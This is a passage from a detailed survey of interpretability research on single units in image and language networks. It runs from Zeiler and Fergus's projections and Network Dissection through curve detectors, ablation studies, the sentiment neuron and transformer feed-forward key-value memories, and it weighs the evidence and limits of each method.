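To check the projections, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over three test images and recorded the activity of the layer-5 channel that had responded most strongly to each. The activity dropped sharply when the square covered the structure visible in the projection. This test resembles those in which Desimone and colleagues removed parts of a face. It is better evidence than the projection's appearance because it shows what happens when the supposed cause is missing. However, three images are a small sample for validating the whole display.

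They recorded the classifier's answer at the same time, and it did not always depend on the same thing as the channel.

| Main subject of the image | What the strongest channel responded to | What the classifier's answer depended on most |
|---|---|---|
| A Pomeranian with a ball | The dog's face | The dog's face |
| A car | Text on the car | The wheel |
| A dog, with people | Faces | The dog |

In two of the three images, even a correct description of the most active channel would have explained the classification poorly, because the network combines many channels and the most active one does not necessarily influence the output most.

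The projections were useful even when nobody named the units. Zeiler and Fergus used them to examine the first two layers of AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They found that the first layer covered medium-sized detail poorly and that the second contained artefacts. They reduced the width of the first filters from 11 pixels to 7 and moved them in steps of 2 pixels instead of 4. After these changes, the network's top five guesses missed the right class for 16.5% of images, down from 18.2%.

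*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) points out that the deconvolutional network computes nearly the same thing as the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would alter the activation. They differ in how they pass a signal back through a rectifier toward the pixels. The gradient calculation sets the signal to zero wherever the rectifier output zero on the forward pass, while the deconvolutional network sets it to zero wherever the signal itself is negative.

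This small difference can change the picture greatly. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) gave a classifier a photograph of a tabby cat and traced its scores for different classes back to the pixels. The gradient changed greatly from class to class but looked noisy. The deconvolutional picture was much clearer but stayed almost the same for every class. They explain this mathematically as partial recovery of the input image, which can happen even in a network with random weights if it uses max pooling.

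A clear picture therefore does not prove that the method has found what activates the unit. But Nie and colleagues traced class scores, which depend on the whole image, while Zeiler and Fergus traced single activations in earlier layers. The grass example and the grey-square tests suggest that Zeiler and Fergus's projections did contain some information about what caused the activations.

### Using a unit as an object detector

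In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) called the deconvolutional approach "visually attractive" but proposed a simpler display to complement it. Their system finds objects in photographs. One program proposes about 2,000 regions of each photograph that might contain an object. The system then stretches each region to 227 × 227 pixels, runs it through a convolutional network, and scores the network's output for each class of object, such as "dog" or "bus".

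For the display, they replaced the class score with a single unit's activation, as if that unit were an object detector. They calculated the activation for about 10 million regions from photographs they had not used for training and sorted the regions from highest to lowest. They then removed regions that overlapped too much with a higher-ranked one and displayed the top regions.

Without the removal step, a list could fill up with slightly different crops of one dog. The usual measure of overlap is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If two squares 100 pixels wide are offset horizontally by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 square pixels and cover 12,000, so their overlap is 0.67. With a limit of 0.5, the program would drop the square with the lower activation. Removing overlaps makes the list more varied, but the list is then no longer simply the inputs with the highest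 activations.

Girshick and colleagues wrote that their method lets a unit "speak for itself" by showing exactly which inputs it fires on. They did not build or reconstruct an image, and they avoided averaging so that different kinds of input would remain visible.

Their main figure has a row for each of six units, showing the 16 image regions that activated the unit most. A white outline marks the unit's receptive field, and a number gives the activation. One row shows people, another shows text, and others show red blobs or shiny reflections. The researchers concluded that the network combines a few units tuned to object classes with many that together represent shape, texture, colour and material.

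One of the six units responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. An average, or a list of only one or two regions, might not have shown this. The ranked images alone aren't enough to tell whether the unit has two meanings, because a dog's eyes and nose are also dark spots on a lighter background, and the unit might respond to spots in both cases. Tanaka's method of simplifying the image step by step could help to decide this.

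The researchers' choices shaped what the images showed about a unit. They took the regions from a benchmark for detecting 20 kinds of object, and the program that proposed the regions looks for things that might be objects, so patches of plain sky or lawn may have had less chance of appearing. They had also trained the network further on photographs from the same benchmark. They displayed only the top 16 of 10 million regions, or one in 625,000.

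### Ranking images along random directions

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that a striking picture can make people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not it represents the network accurately. They recommend comparing such pictures with a meaningful baseline. For ranked images, the baseline could be a ranking by something other than a single unit.

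Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made this comparison in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Two of them had worked on the methods the paper questioned. Dumitru Erhan was the lead author of the 2009 report, and Rob Fergus had developed the deconvolutional display with Matthew Zeiler. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that inspecting single units assumes that the units form a "distinguished basis", meaning that they show what a layer represents better than other combinations of activations do.

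Let φ(x) be the list of all activations in a layer for the image x. The activation of unit i is the inner product

⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩,

where eᵢ is a list with 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. If a list v of random weights replaces eᵢ, the inner product ⟨φ(x), v⟩ is a random mixture of all the units in the layer. One can rank images by this number in exactly the same way.

Szegedy and colleagues displayed the top images for several units and several random directions in two networks, a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet. They used images that neither network had been trained on. For the digits, they described what the images in each set shared.

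| Single units | Random directions |
|---|---|
| Lower round stroke | Upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke |
| Upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke | Lower left loop |
| Left, upper round stroke | Round top stroke |
| Diagonal straight stroke | Right, upper round stroke |

Without the headings, a reader could hardly tell which column describes the units. The rows of photographs for AlexNet also seemed meaningful for both units and random directions. The researchers concluded that single units are no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

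An imaginary layer with two units shows how this can happen. The first two columns of numbers give the units' average activations for images of twos, fives and sevens, and the other columns give two arbitrary mixtures of those activations.

| Digit | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2 | −0.8 × unit 1 − 0.6 × unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 4 | 1 | 3.2 | −3.8 |
| Five | 1 | 4 | 3.8 | −3.2 |
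| Seven | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | −1.4 |

If the images of each digit stay close to these averages, every ranking begins with a single kind of digit: twos for unit 1, fives for unit 2 and the first mixture, and sevens for the second mixture, even though no unit responds especially strongly to sevens. The lists are coherent because the layer gives similar activations to similar images, which affects rankings along almost any direction. Only a mixture that scores twos and fives about equally, such as one with equal positive weights, would put them together at the top.

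The same reasoning may explain why Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators later found patterns in sentences ranked along random directions. A coherent list still shows which images in the collection activate the unit most, but it is no longer good evidence that the network represents the property those images share in that unit rather than across the whole layer.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that most of the meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units, but their comparison does not establish this. They judged a few rows of images by eye, without scoring coherence, so they could have missed a moderate advantage for the units. They also did not show rows of randomly chosen images, a control that Bolukbasi and colleagues included.

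The comparison also does not show that units and random directions play the same part in the network. The rectifier, for example, acts on each unit separately, so units have a role in the computation that arbitrary mixtures of them lack. Two rankings can both look coherent at the top even if one misses more of the inputs that share the property, or if changing the activation affects the output differently in each case.

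Another result in the same paper limits what any ranking of existing images can establish. For every network and image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a change, usually hard to see, that made the network misclassify the image. In some examples, AlexNet classified slightly altered pictures of various things as ostriches. Even if all the top photographs for the "ostrich" output showed ostriches, it would not follow that only ostriches activate it strongly, because the collection contains no images altered in this way.

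To find out whether units have any advantage over other directions, researchers needed to measure how closely both match concepts. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites a later experiment that made this comparison and found that single units match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do.

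## Labelling and measuring image units, 2014 to 2021

Zeiler and Fergus, like Girshick and colleagues, decided for themselves what a unit's top images had in common. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) asked paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to do this, and used their answers to score each unit.

Zhou and colleagues studied two networks with the same design as AlexNet. One had learned to recognize 1,000 kinds of object from ImageNet. The other had learned to recognize 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bookstores, from a collection called Places, without labels for the objects in the pictures. The researchers wanted to know whether the scene network had learned to detect objects anyway, since a bed is a good clue that a room is a bedroom.

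They first borrowed Tanaka's idea of simplifying a picture, but tracked the network's classification instead of one unit's response. Starting with a correctly classified picture, a program repeatedly removed the object whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of the simplified bedrooms, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%.

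### Sixty images for each unit

Zhou and colleagues ranked about 200,000 images, roughly half of them scenes and half objects, by how strongly they activated each unit. They then covered small patches of the top images, at about 5,000 positions per image, and recorded how much each patch changed the unit's activation. In the last convolutional layer, a unit could in theory respond to a square 195 pixels wide, but the region that affected its activation was only about 72 pixels wide, or a seventh of the area. The workers who named the units saw images with this region marked, so they were less likely to name a unit after something in the background.

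For each unit, a worker looked at the top 60 images and did three things:

1. Name the theme that the images share, in any words.
2. Mark the images that don't fit the theme.
3. Assign the theme to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes.

To catch careless answers, the researchers added three images to which the unit responded very negatively. Workers could submit only if they had marked these as not fitting.

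A unit's precision was the share of its 60 images that fitted the theme. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%. In both networks, simple elements and colours were more common in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the later ones. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units, or 55%, detected objects. Several units often detected the same kind of object. Six responded to lamps, for example, each to a particular type.

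The number of units that detected a kind of object correlated more strongly with how many scene categories the object is the best clue to (0.84) than with how often it appears in scenes (0.54). This suggests that the units were related to the task.

A weakness of the precision score is that workers chose the theme from the same images they then used to judge it. Suppose a unit's top 60 images show 40 dogs, 15 cats and 5 other things. The unit fails with a precision of 67% if the worker writes "dog", but scores 92% if the worker writes "animal".

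The score also depends on only 60 images. Gale and colleagues found a unit in AlexNet with 59 Monarch butterflies among its top 60 images, a precision of 98%. Their collection had 1,241 Monarchs, so a list of 60 images could include at most about 5% of them. Of the 1,241, 72 did not activate the unit at all. At the threshold that best separated Monarchs from other images, about 99% of the images above it showed something else, largely because fewer than two in 1,000 images in the collection showed a Monarch. Gale and colleagues concluded that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other things.

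### Replacing the workers with labelled pixels

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues automated the naming of units. They measured how well each unit marked where each concept on a fixed list appeared in a picture.

1. Collect images in which every concept already has a label. Their dataset, Broden, combines five earlier collections and has labels for about 1,200 scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels apply to particular pixels.
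2. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation a at every position.
3. Find the threshold T that the activation exceeds at 0.5% of all positions, so that P(a > T) = 0.005.
4. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the region M where the activation reaches T.
5. For each concept, compare M with the region L that shows the concept, and calculate the intersection over union,

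 IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|,

 where the sums count pixels over all images that have a label of the same category, such as colours or objects.
6. If the highest IoU is above 0.04, name the unit after that concept.

Broden has about 60,000 images, so a unit with a 13 by 13 activation map produces about 10 million activations across the dataset. About 51,000 of these are in the top 0.5%. This is far more evidence than 60 images, but it still comes only from the unit's highest activations.

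Unlike precision, IoU also counts misses. The table shows how IoU works for a unit that marks 50 of every 10,000 pixels.

| Pixels that show the concept | Marked pixels that show it | IoU | Does the unit get the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50/50 = 1.00 | Yes |
| 200 | 50 | 50/200 = 0.25 | Yes |
| 50 | 4 | 4/96 = 0.042 | Yes |
| 1,500 | 50 | 50/1,500 = 0.033 | No |

A unit can get a label even if 46 of its 50 marked pixels show something else. The four matching pixels are still 16 times as many as chance would give, so the label contains some information, but calling such a unit a "detector" overstates how well it picks out the concept. Conversely, a unit that marks only sky may get no label because it misses too much of the sky. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

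Network Dissection (2017) checked its labels by showing people 15 images for each unit in an AlexNet trained on Places, with the most active regions highlighted, and asking whether a phrase described most of them. It counted only units for which people had agreed with an earlier human label.

| Convolutional layer | Units with an agreed human label | Human labels that a second group accepted | Network Dissection labels that people accepted |
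|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In the last layer, 71% of the 194 units is about 138, a little over half of the layer. The automatic labels were worst in the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures did not cover most of what people saw. Some disagreements are hard to settle. For example, people named one unit "windows" and the program named it "chequered", but a building with rows of windows fits both labels.

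Gale and colleagues took the unit with the highest overlap score for "bus" in each of three networks and ranked ImageNet pictures by how strongly they activated each one. On average, buses activated the units more than other things did, but none of the three reached a precision of 75%. Some disagreement with the overlap scores is to be expected, because those scores came from different pictures and ImageNet labels apply to whole images, but the units were still not literally bus detectors.

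### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues had a score that a program could compute for any direction, so they could test Szegedy and colleagues' conclusion that single units are no better than random mixtures of units. They replaced the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of the Places network with 256 mixtures of them. If f(x) is the list of activations for an image x, the new list is Qf(x), where Q is a random rotation.

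A rotation loses no information. Suppose one unit has an activation of 5 for lamps and 0 for beds, and another has 0 for lamps and 5 for beds. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two mixtures of the original units.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | 0.71 × unit 1 + 0.71 × unit 2 | −0.71 × unit 1 + 0.71 × unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| Bed | 0 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Reversing the rotation recovers the original activations exactly, so the rest of the network can still give the same answers. But the first mixture no longer distinguishes lamps from beds, and no mixture is high only for lamps.

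The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. If concepts lined up with most directions equally well, the rotation would have changed which concepts the program found but not how many. Partial rotations had smaller effects, which grew with the angle. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, also concludes that units are significantly more interpretable than an arbitrary set of directions.

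The two findings are compatible because they come from different tests. Szegedy and colleagues checked whether a few top images had something in common, which is likely for almost any direction. Bau and colleagues checked whether the top 0.5% of activations across a whole dataset fell on one concept. A random direction can pass the first test and fail the second, which is harder. It may also follow a consistent visual pattern that Broden has no label for, so the 80% may overstate the difference.

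A network can perform well without aligned units, since the rotated network gives the same answers. Bau and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a network with batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. The network's accuracy was 50.5%, compared with 50.0% without it, but far fewer concepts matched its units.

### A page for every neuron

Ranked images became much easier to consult when researchers published tools for browsing whole networks. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues released one such toolbox with their 2015 paper, *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. It shows each layer's activations as a network processes an image. Its documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Deep Visualization Toolbox*, shows the main window with a channel that responds to car wheels.

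In April 2020, OpenAI launched Microscope, a website with a page for every neuron in the significant layers of several well-known image networks. According to InfoQ (2020), the site includes images generated by optimization, dataset images that make a neuron fire strongly, and plots of responses to families of synthetic images. Producing these for a whole network can take hundreds of GPU hours. Looking up a neuron took seconds instead of minutes because the results were already online.

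Each neuron also had its own web address, so readers could check what others wrote about it. OpenAI gave the example of a claim that one neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image classifier, detects cars using input from a wheel detector and a window detector. A reader could open all three neurons' pages and see whether the images fit the names. The connections were harder to check because the site did not at first show the weights between neurons.

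### One curve detector across its whole range

Microscope's three main contributors also worked on *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020), a much slower study of ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1. These neurons seemed to respond to curves, each at a different tilt. The team had expected the study to take a week, but it took months. They chose curves partly because researchers disagreed about whether neurons track meaningful properties at all, and curves are simple enough to draw and test.

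Many of the images that activate neuron 379 most strongly show clocks, so someone who saw only the top images might call it a clock detector. Cammarata and colleagues instead sampled images at random from every level of activation, including negative values that the rectifier would set to zero.

| Activation before the rectifier | What the images mostly showed |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Clear curves at the neuron's preferred tilt |
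| Weakly positive | Imperfect curves, too flat or slightly off in tilt |
| Near zero | Straight lines or no arcs, with some curves about 45° off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45° off |

A list of top-activating examples contains only the first row. The bottom row shows that the neuron contrasts one tilt with others, but it would also be missing from any list based on the neuron's final output, just as inhibition was hard to see in Hubel and Wiesel's nearly silent cells. Later recordings from the monkey visual cortex likewise showed that cells have anti-preferred stimuli as well as preferred ones, and that both are needed to predict a cell's responses.

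Next, without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 of the sampled images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves. The groups separated clearly by activation. Some images that activated the neuron did not seem to contain a curve, but the researchers found faint curves in many of these images when they traced the activation back to neurons in the previous layer. The tracing also showed that the neuron responded to the curves in the clock pictures.

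The hardest question was how much the strong activations matter. The neuron fires for only 11% of inputs, and usually weakly. Most of the images that Cammarata would have classed as curves activate it weakly or not at all, because such weakly activating images are far more common. The researchers therefore thought labelling errors would dominate a hit rate, so they weighted each image by its activation instead. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. The faint curves partly support this explanation, but with only 55% of the output accounted for, it remains open to doubt.

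They then tested the neuron on curves they had drawn, much as physiologists had used bars and slits. Some simple drawings raised its activation to 24 standard deviations above average. The activation changed with the curve's tilt, as in a tuning curve, but hardly with colour or brightness. Angles activated the neuron less than curves did, though rounder angles activated it more than sharper ones. Tiny changes to a drawing could also shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the neuron is not a fully reliable curve detector.

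In the follow-up study *Curve Circuits* (2021), the group built artificial curve detectors by hand, using what they had learned about the network's weights. These detectors responded to synthetic curves much as the original neurons did, which is strong evidence that the group understood how those neurons work.

Cammarata and colleagues nevertheless defended quick inspection. They had understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance, and they considered dataset examples together with generated images strong evidence of what a neuron does. In one case, dataset examples led them to reinterpret the results of other tests. Neuron 406 in a later layer seemed to detect upward curves, but it also responded to two other tilts for no obvious reason. The dataset examples showed the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so the researchers thought of it as a detector for tilted circles.

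The neurons covered some tilts less well than others, leaving gaps between their tuning curves. Researchers who later trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1 found additional curve features, including one that fits into one of these gaps. Collecting the top images for every neuron would not have revealed this feature, because no single neuron corresponds to it.

### Removing selective units

All of this work describes what activates a unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units with the clearest preferences matter most to the network. They measured preference with an index borrowed from neuroscience,

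selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for its best class and μ_other is the mean for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. They then removed, or ablated, each unit by fixing its activation at zero, and recorded how much worse the network performed.

In a network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. The negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and there was none in the later layers. In an ImageNet network, removing selective units also did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned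 that studying highly selective units, or the inputs that activate single units most strongly, may be misleading.

They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features. The difference matters for top-activating examples because a curve detector responds to clocks, cups and wheels, so it would have low class selectivity even if it detected curves reliably.

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, by Zhou, Bau and others, accepts the result but shows that average accuracy can hide large losses in single classes. Removing a unit whose top images showed beds lowered a scene network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%. But accuracy fell by 15 percentage points for bedrooms and by 23 for youth hostels, or 46 of the 200 test pictures in that class. With 365 classes of equal size, a 15-point drop in one class lowers the average by only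 0.04 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy in some class by over 10 points.

Picking the worst of 365 classes will exaggerate the damage somewhat, because some classes look worse by chance. But the damaged classes matched the units' top images well. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs, with a drop of 50 points for waterfalls. This is better evidence for the labels than any agreement among people looking at the images, because the top images predicted what the network would get wrong. Selectivity also predicted the damage to the worst-affected class well. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for only a few, and some for none.

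Ablation can also miss a unit's contribution if another unit does the same job. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalized class selectivity in all units at once. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, they could reduce average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around two points. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than two points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. When they reduced selectivity in single units, mixtures of units also became less selective, so the selectivity had not simply moved into the mixtures.

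Networks can therefore work without units that prefer one class. An ordinary network may still use the selective units it has, and the bed and waterfall units suggest that it does. Similarly, Thomas and colleagues' analysis of tree neurons didn't show what the monkey's brain uses.

### Three assumptions behind a picture of a unit

In their position paper later the same year, Leavitt and Morcos argued that research on single units relies too much on intuition. They describe the measurement of selectivity as a practice "imported from neuroscience", citing Adrian, Hubel and Wiesel, and Barlow. In their view, pictures of what activates a unit encourage people to assume that:

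- the picture is representative of how the unit behaves;
- the unit is responsible for a clearly defined part of the task;
- the unit's behaviour is representative of the network's.

Labels based on selectivity, they add, encourage the last two assumptions as well.

Researchers can test whether a picture is representative by sampling the rest of the unit's activation range, as Cammarata and colleagues did for neuron 379. A good result for one neuron does not show that pictures of other neurons are representative. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* had already objected in 2016 that methods for generating images assume each neuron detects only one type of feature.

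Leavitt and Morcos illustrate how optimized images can mislead with the example of a unit that responds to random noise. Optimization may produce a plain grey square for this unit, because grey is the average of all noise images, although no noise image looks like that. Ranked images are safer in this case, because noise images are almost never close to plain grey. For a 100 by 100 image of noise with a standard deviation of 1 per pixel, the distance from grey is almost always between 97 and 103, so even the top-ranked image would look like static.

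Judging by the ablations, the bed unit seems to have at least a roughly defined function, but it affects several classes, and other units also help to recognize bedrooms. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40.

There is much less support for the idea that one unit can represent a network. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020), Dey, Taylor and colleagues therefore looked for properties that explain the responses of many units together. In the first two layers of InceptionV1, their program found the angle and spacing of edges and several colour contrasts, all of which they had expected from earlier studies of single neurons. People still had to decide what each dimension meant by looking at generated images, and Dey and colleagues warned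 that people are more likely to notice the changes they expect.

Leavitt and Morcos also suggested a test that could prove a label wrong. If individual curve neurons matter, removing them should make the network worse at recognizing round objects, and removing more selective neurons should do more damage. If the network relies more on curve information spread across many units, removing the corresponding mixture of units should do more damage than removing any single neuron.

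## Ranked text and the first language-model neuron viewers, 2015 to 2022

To show what activates an image unit, a researcher has to pick images from a collection. A language model computes a new activation for each unit at every step of a text, so a researcher can instead print an ordinary passage and colour each character by the unit's activation there. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* for small networks that predict the next character.

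They trained some networks on *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and others on the source code of the Linux kernel (6.2 million). The coloured passages come from LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read one character at a time and carry information forward in memory cells. Each cell holds a number c, which the network updates at every character:

new c = f × old c + i × g.

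Here f, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old value the cell keeps. The candidate value g lies between −1 and 1, and i sets how much of it to add. If f stays near 1 and i near 0, the cell holds its value over many characters. Each character's colour showed tanh(c), which squeezes c into the range from −1 (red) to +1 (blue).

One cell's value was high at the start of each line and fell with every character until the next line began. Other cells were active inside quotation marks, inside comments, or in the condition after an "if". Another became more active as the code's indentation increased. The quote cell kept track of a quotation about 230 characters long, although the training procedure traced errors back through only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that such cells develop on shorter passages and then generalize to longer ones.

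The line-length cell's values are highest at the start of a line, so a ranked list of its top examples would show only line beginnings, and a reader would probably call the cell a new-line detector. The coloured text shows the value falling gradually along the line, which suggests a counter. It also shows where the quote cell is inactive, so a reader can look for missed quotations and false alarms on the same page.

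But the passage has to contain whatever the cell responds to. If a cell is active on one character in 100,000, at random places, a page of 3,000 characters has only a 3% chance of showing it active. Lines and quotations are common enough to avoid this problem. *LSTMVis* (2016), which presents a tool for exploring how such networks' internal states change over a text, notes that it was still unclear whether the networks learn phrases, grammar or topics. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process* (2017) argues that inspecting cells one by one rarely gives definite, quantitative conclusions and becomes less useful as networks grow.

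### A unit for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, used a different method to find a unit. They trained an LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews for about a month. Its only task was to predict the next byte, which in English text is usually one character. They then ran labelled reviews through the network and gave its final activations to a simple classifier, which used a weighted sum of the activations to decide whether each review was positive or negative. One unit stood out when they examined the classifier's weights.

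The researchers plotted a histogram of this unit's final values on IMDB film reviews. It had two clearly separated humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive ones. A histogram covers every review, including those with intermediate values, so it shows how far the two groups overlap. The top 20 reviews would probably all have been positive or all negative, depending on the unit's sign, and would not have shown the overlap. With a single threshold on the unit, the researchers classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096 units.

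They also coloured the text of six reviews, drawn at random from 100 in which the unit's values contrasted strongly. The unit's value changed with the sentiment within a review. They then fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated new text, and the resulting reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative, respectively. Unlike the histogram and the colours, this is evidence that the unit affects the output.

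The remaining units added only 0.58 points, so Radford and colleagues suggested that this one unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the model retained. Donnelly and Roegiest tested this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019) by training classifiers without the unit. The table gives accuracy on four sets of reviews.

| Units given to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
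|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

The sentiment unit predicts sentiment well, but the other units together contain nearly the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. Most of these classifiers were more accurate on the Treebank than the sentiment unit alone. It is still unusual for one unit to be nearly as accurate as 100 others combined, so Radford and colleagues had described this unit fairly well. But they wrongly inferred from its accuracy that the other units held little information about sentiment.

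Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's input, not from the language model, so their test has the same limit as the analysis of the monkey's tree neurons.

They also found that the final activations depend heavily on how a text ends. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of each Treebank example reduced the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units from 91.76% to 52.17%. When they averaged each unit's activation over the whole text instead, the extra word did not reduce accuracy. One extra word made little difference to the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced accuracy there to 50.30%. How researchers reduce a unit's many activations to one number therefore affects what the unit seems to measure in text, as it does for image channels.

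### Keys, values and trigger examples

Later language models were mostly transformers, which process text in alternating attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each position separately. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out that feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, but that researchers had studied them less than attention layers.

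They described each unit in such a layer by two lists of weights, a key and a value. Let x be the list of numbers that represents the text up to the current token. The activation of unit i is

mᵢ = max(0, x · kᵢ),

where kᵢ is the unit's key, and the layer's output, apart from a constant, is

Σ mᵢvᵢ,

where vᵢ is its value. For example, if x is (2, 1), a unit with the key (1, 1) has an activation of 3, and a unit with the key (−1, 1) has an activation of 0. The layer then adds three times the first unit's value to its output and nothing from the second. The key determines which texts activate the unit, and the value determines what the unit contributes when it is active.

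Geva and colleagues ranked text to find out what the keys respond to. Their model, trained on Wikipedia articles, had 16 layers of 4,096 units each. They picked ten units at random from each layer.

1. Split every sentence of the training text into prefixes. "I love dogs" gives "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".
2. Compute the unit's activation at the end of each prefix.
3. Keep the 25 prefixes with the highest activations, which they called trigger examples.
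4. Ask a graduate student in language processing to find patterns that occur in at least three of the 25, describe them, and mark which prefixes contain each one.
5. Have the student class each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

The students found at least one pattern for all 160 units, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the prefixes. Most patterns in layers 1 to 9 were shallow. For instance, all the examples given for one unit in the first layer end with "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one unit's prefixes concerned television shows.

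The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per unit, so a single label would often have left something out. But a pattern needed to appear in only three prefixes, which is not a very strict requirement. If a property occurs in 1% of all prefixes, it has about a 0.2% chance of occurring in at least three of 25 random ones. A reader who would notice any of 100 such properties has about an 18% chance of finding at least one, if the properties occur independently. The study had no random sets for comparison and only one student per unit. Chance can hardly explain patterns in all 160 units, but it may have raised the average.

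Geva and colleagues also altered the trigger examples, as Lettvin and colleagues had altered the frog's stimuli. They took the top 50 prefixes for each of 1,600 units and removed the first token, the last token or a random one. Removing the last token changed the activation more than removing the first. The effect of removing the last token was smaller in the upper layers, which supports the students' finding that units there depend less on the exact words.

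They then examined what each unit contributes to the output. A transformer has a table E with a list of numbers for every token it can produce. Multiplying a unit's value by this table gives a score for each token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = softmax(vᵢ · E).

The most probable token is the one the unit promotes most, if the unit's layer represents information the same way the output does. Geva and colleagues called this assumption naive.

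For each unit, they compared this token with the one that followed the top trigger example. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the share of matches rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a random token. For 46 of the 100 values with the highest probability for a single token, at least one of the unit's top 50 examples continued with that token. One of these units promotes "part", and 92% of its top examples continue with that word, including one that ends with "owing in large".

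This comparison concerns the unit's role as well as what activates it, much like the "projective field" that Sejnowski and Lehky described. When the value promotes the next word of the strongest example, weights that weren't used in the ranking also support the label. But the two agree in only 3.5% of cases. For most units, either the value promotes something else or this method of reading it doesn't work.

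A single unit also rarely determines what a layer contributes. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 units, and in at least 68% of cases, the token the layer promoted most was not the top token of any single unit. Researchers still use the key-value description, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these units with the sparse autoencoder features that later became popular.

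### One neuron in four collections

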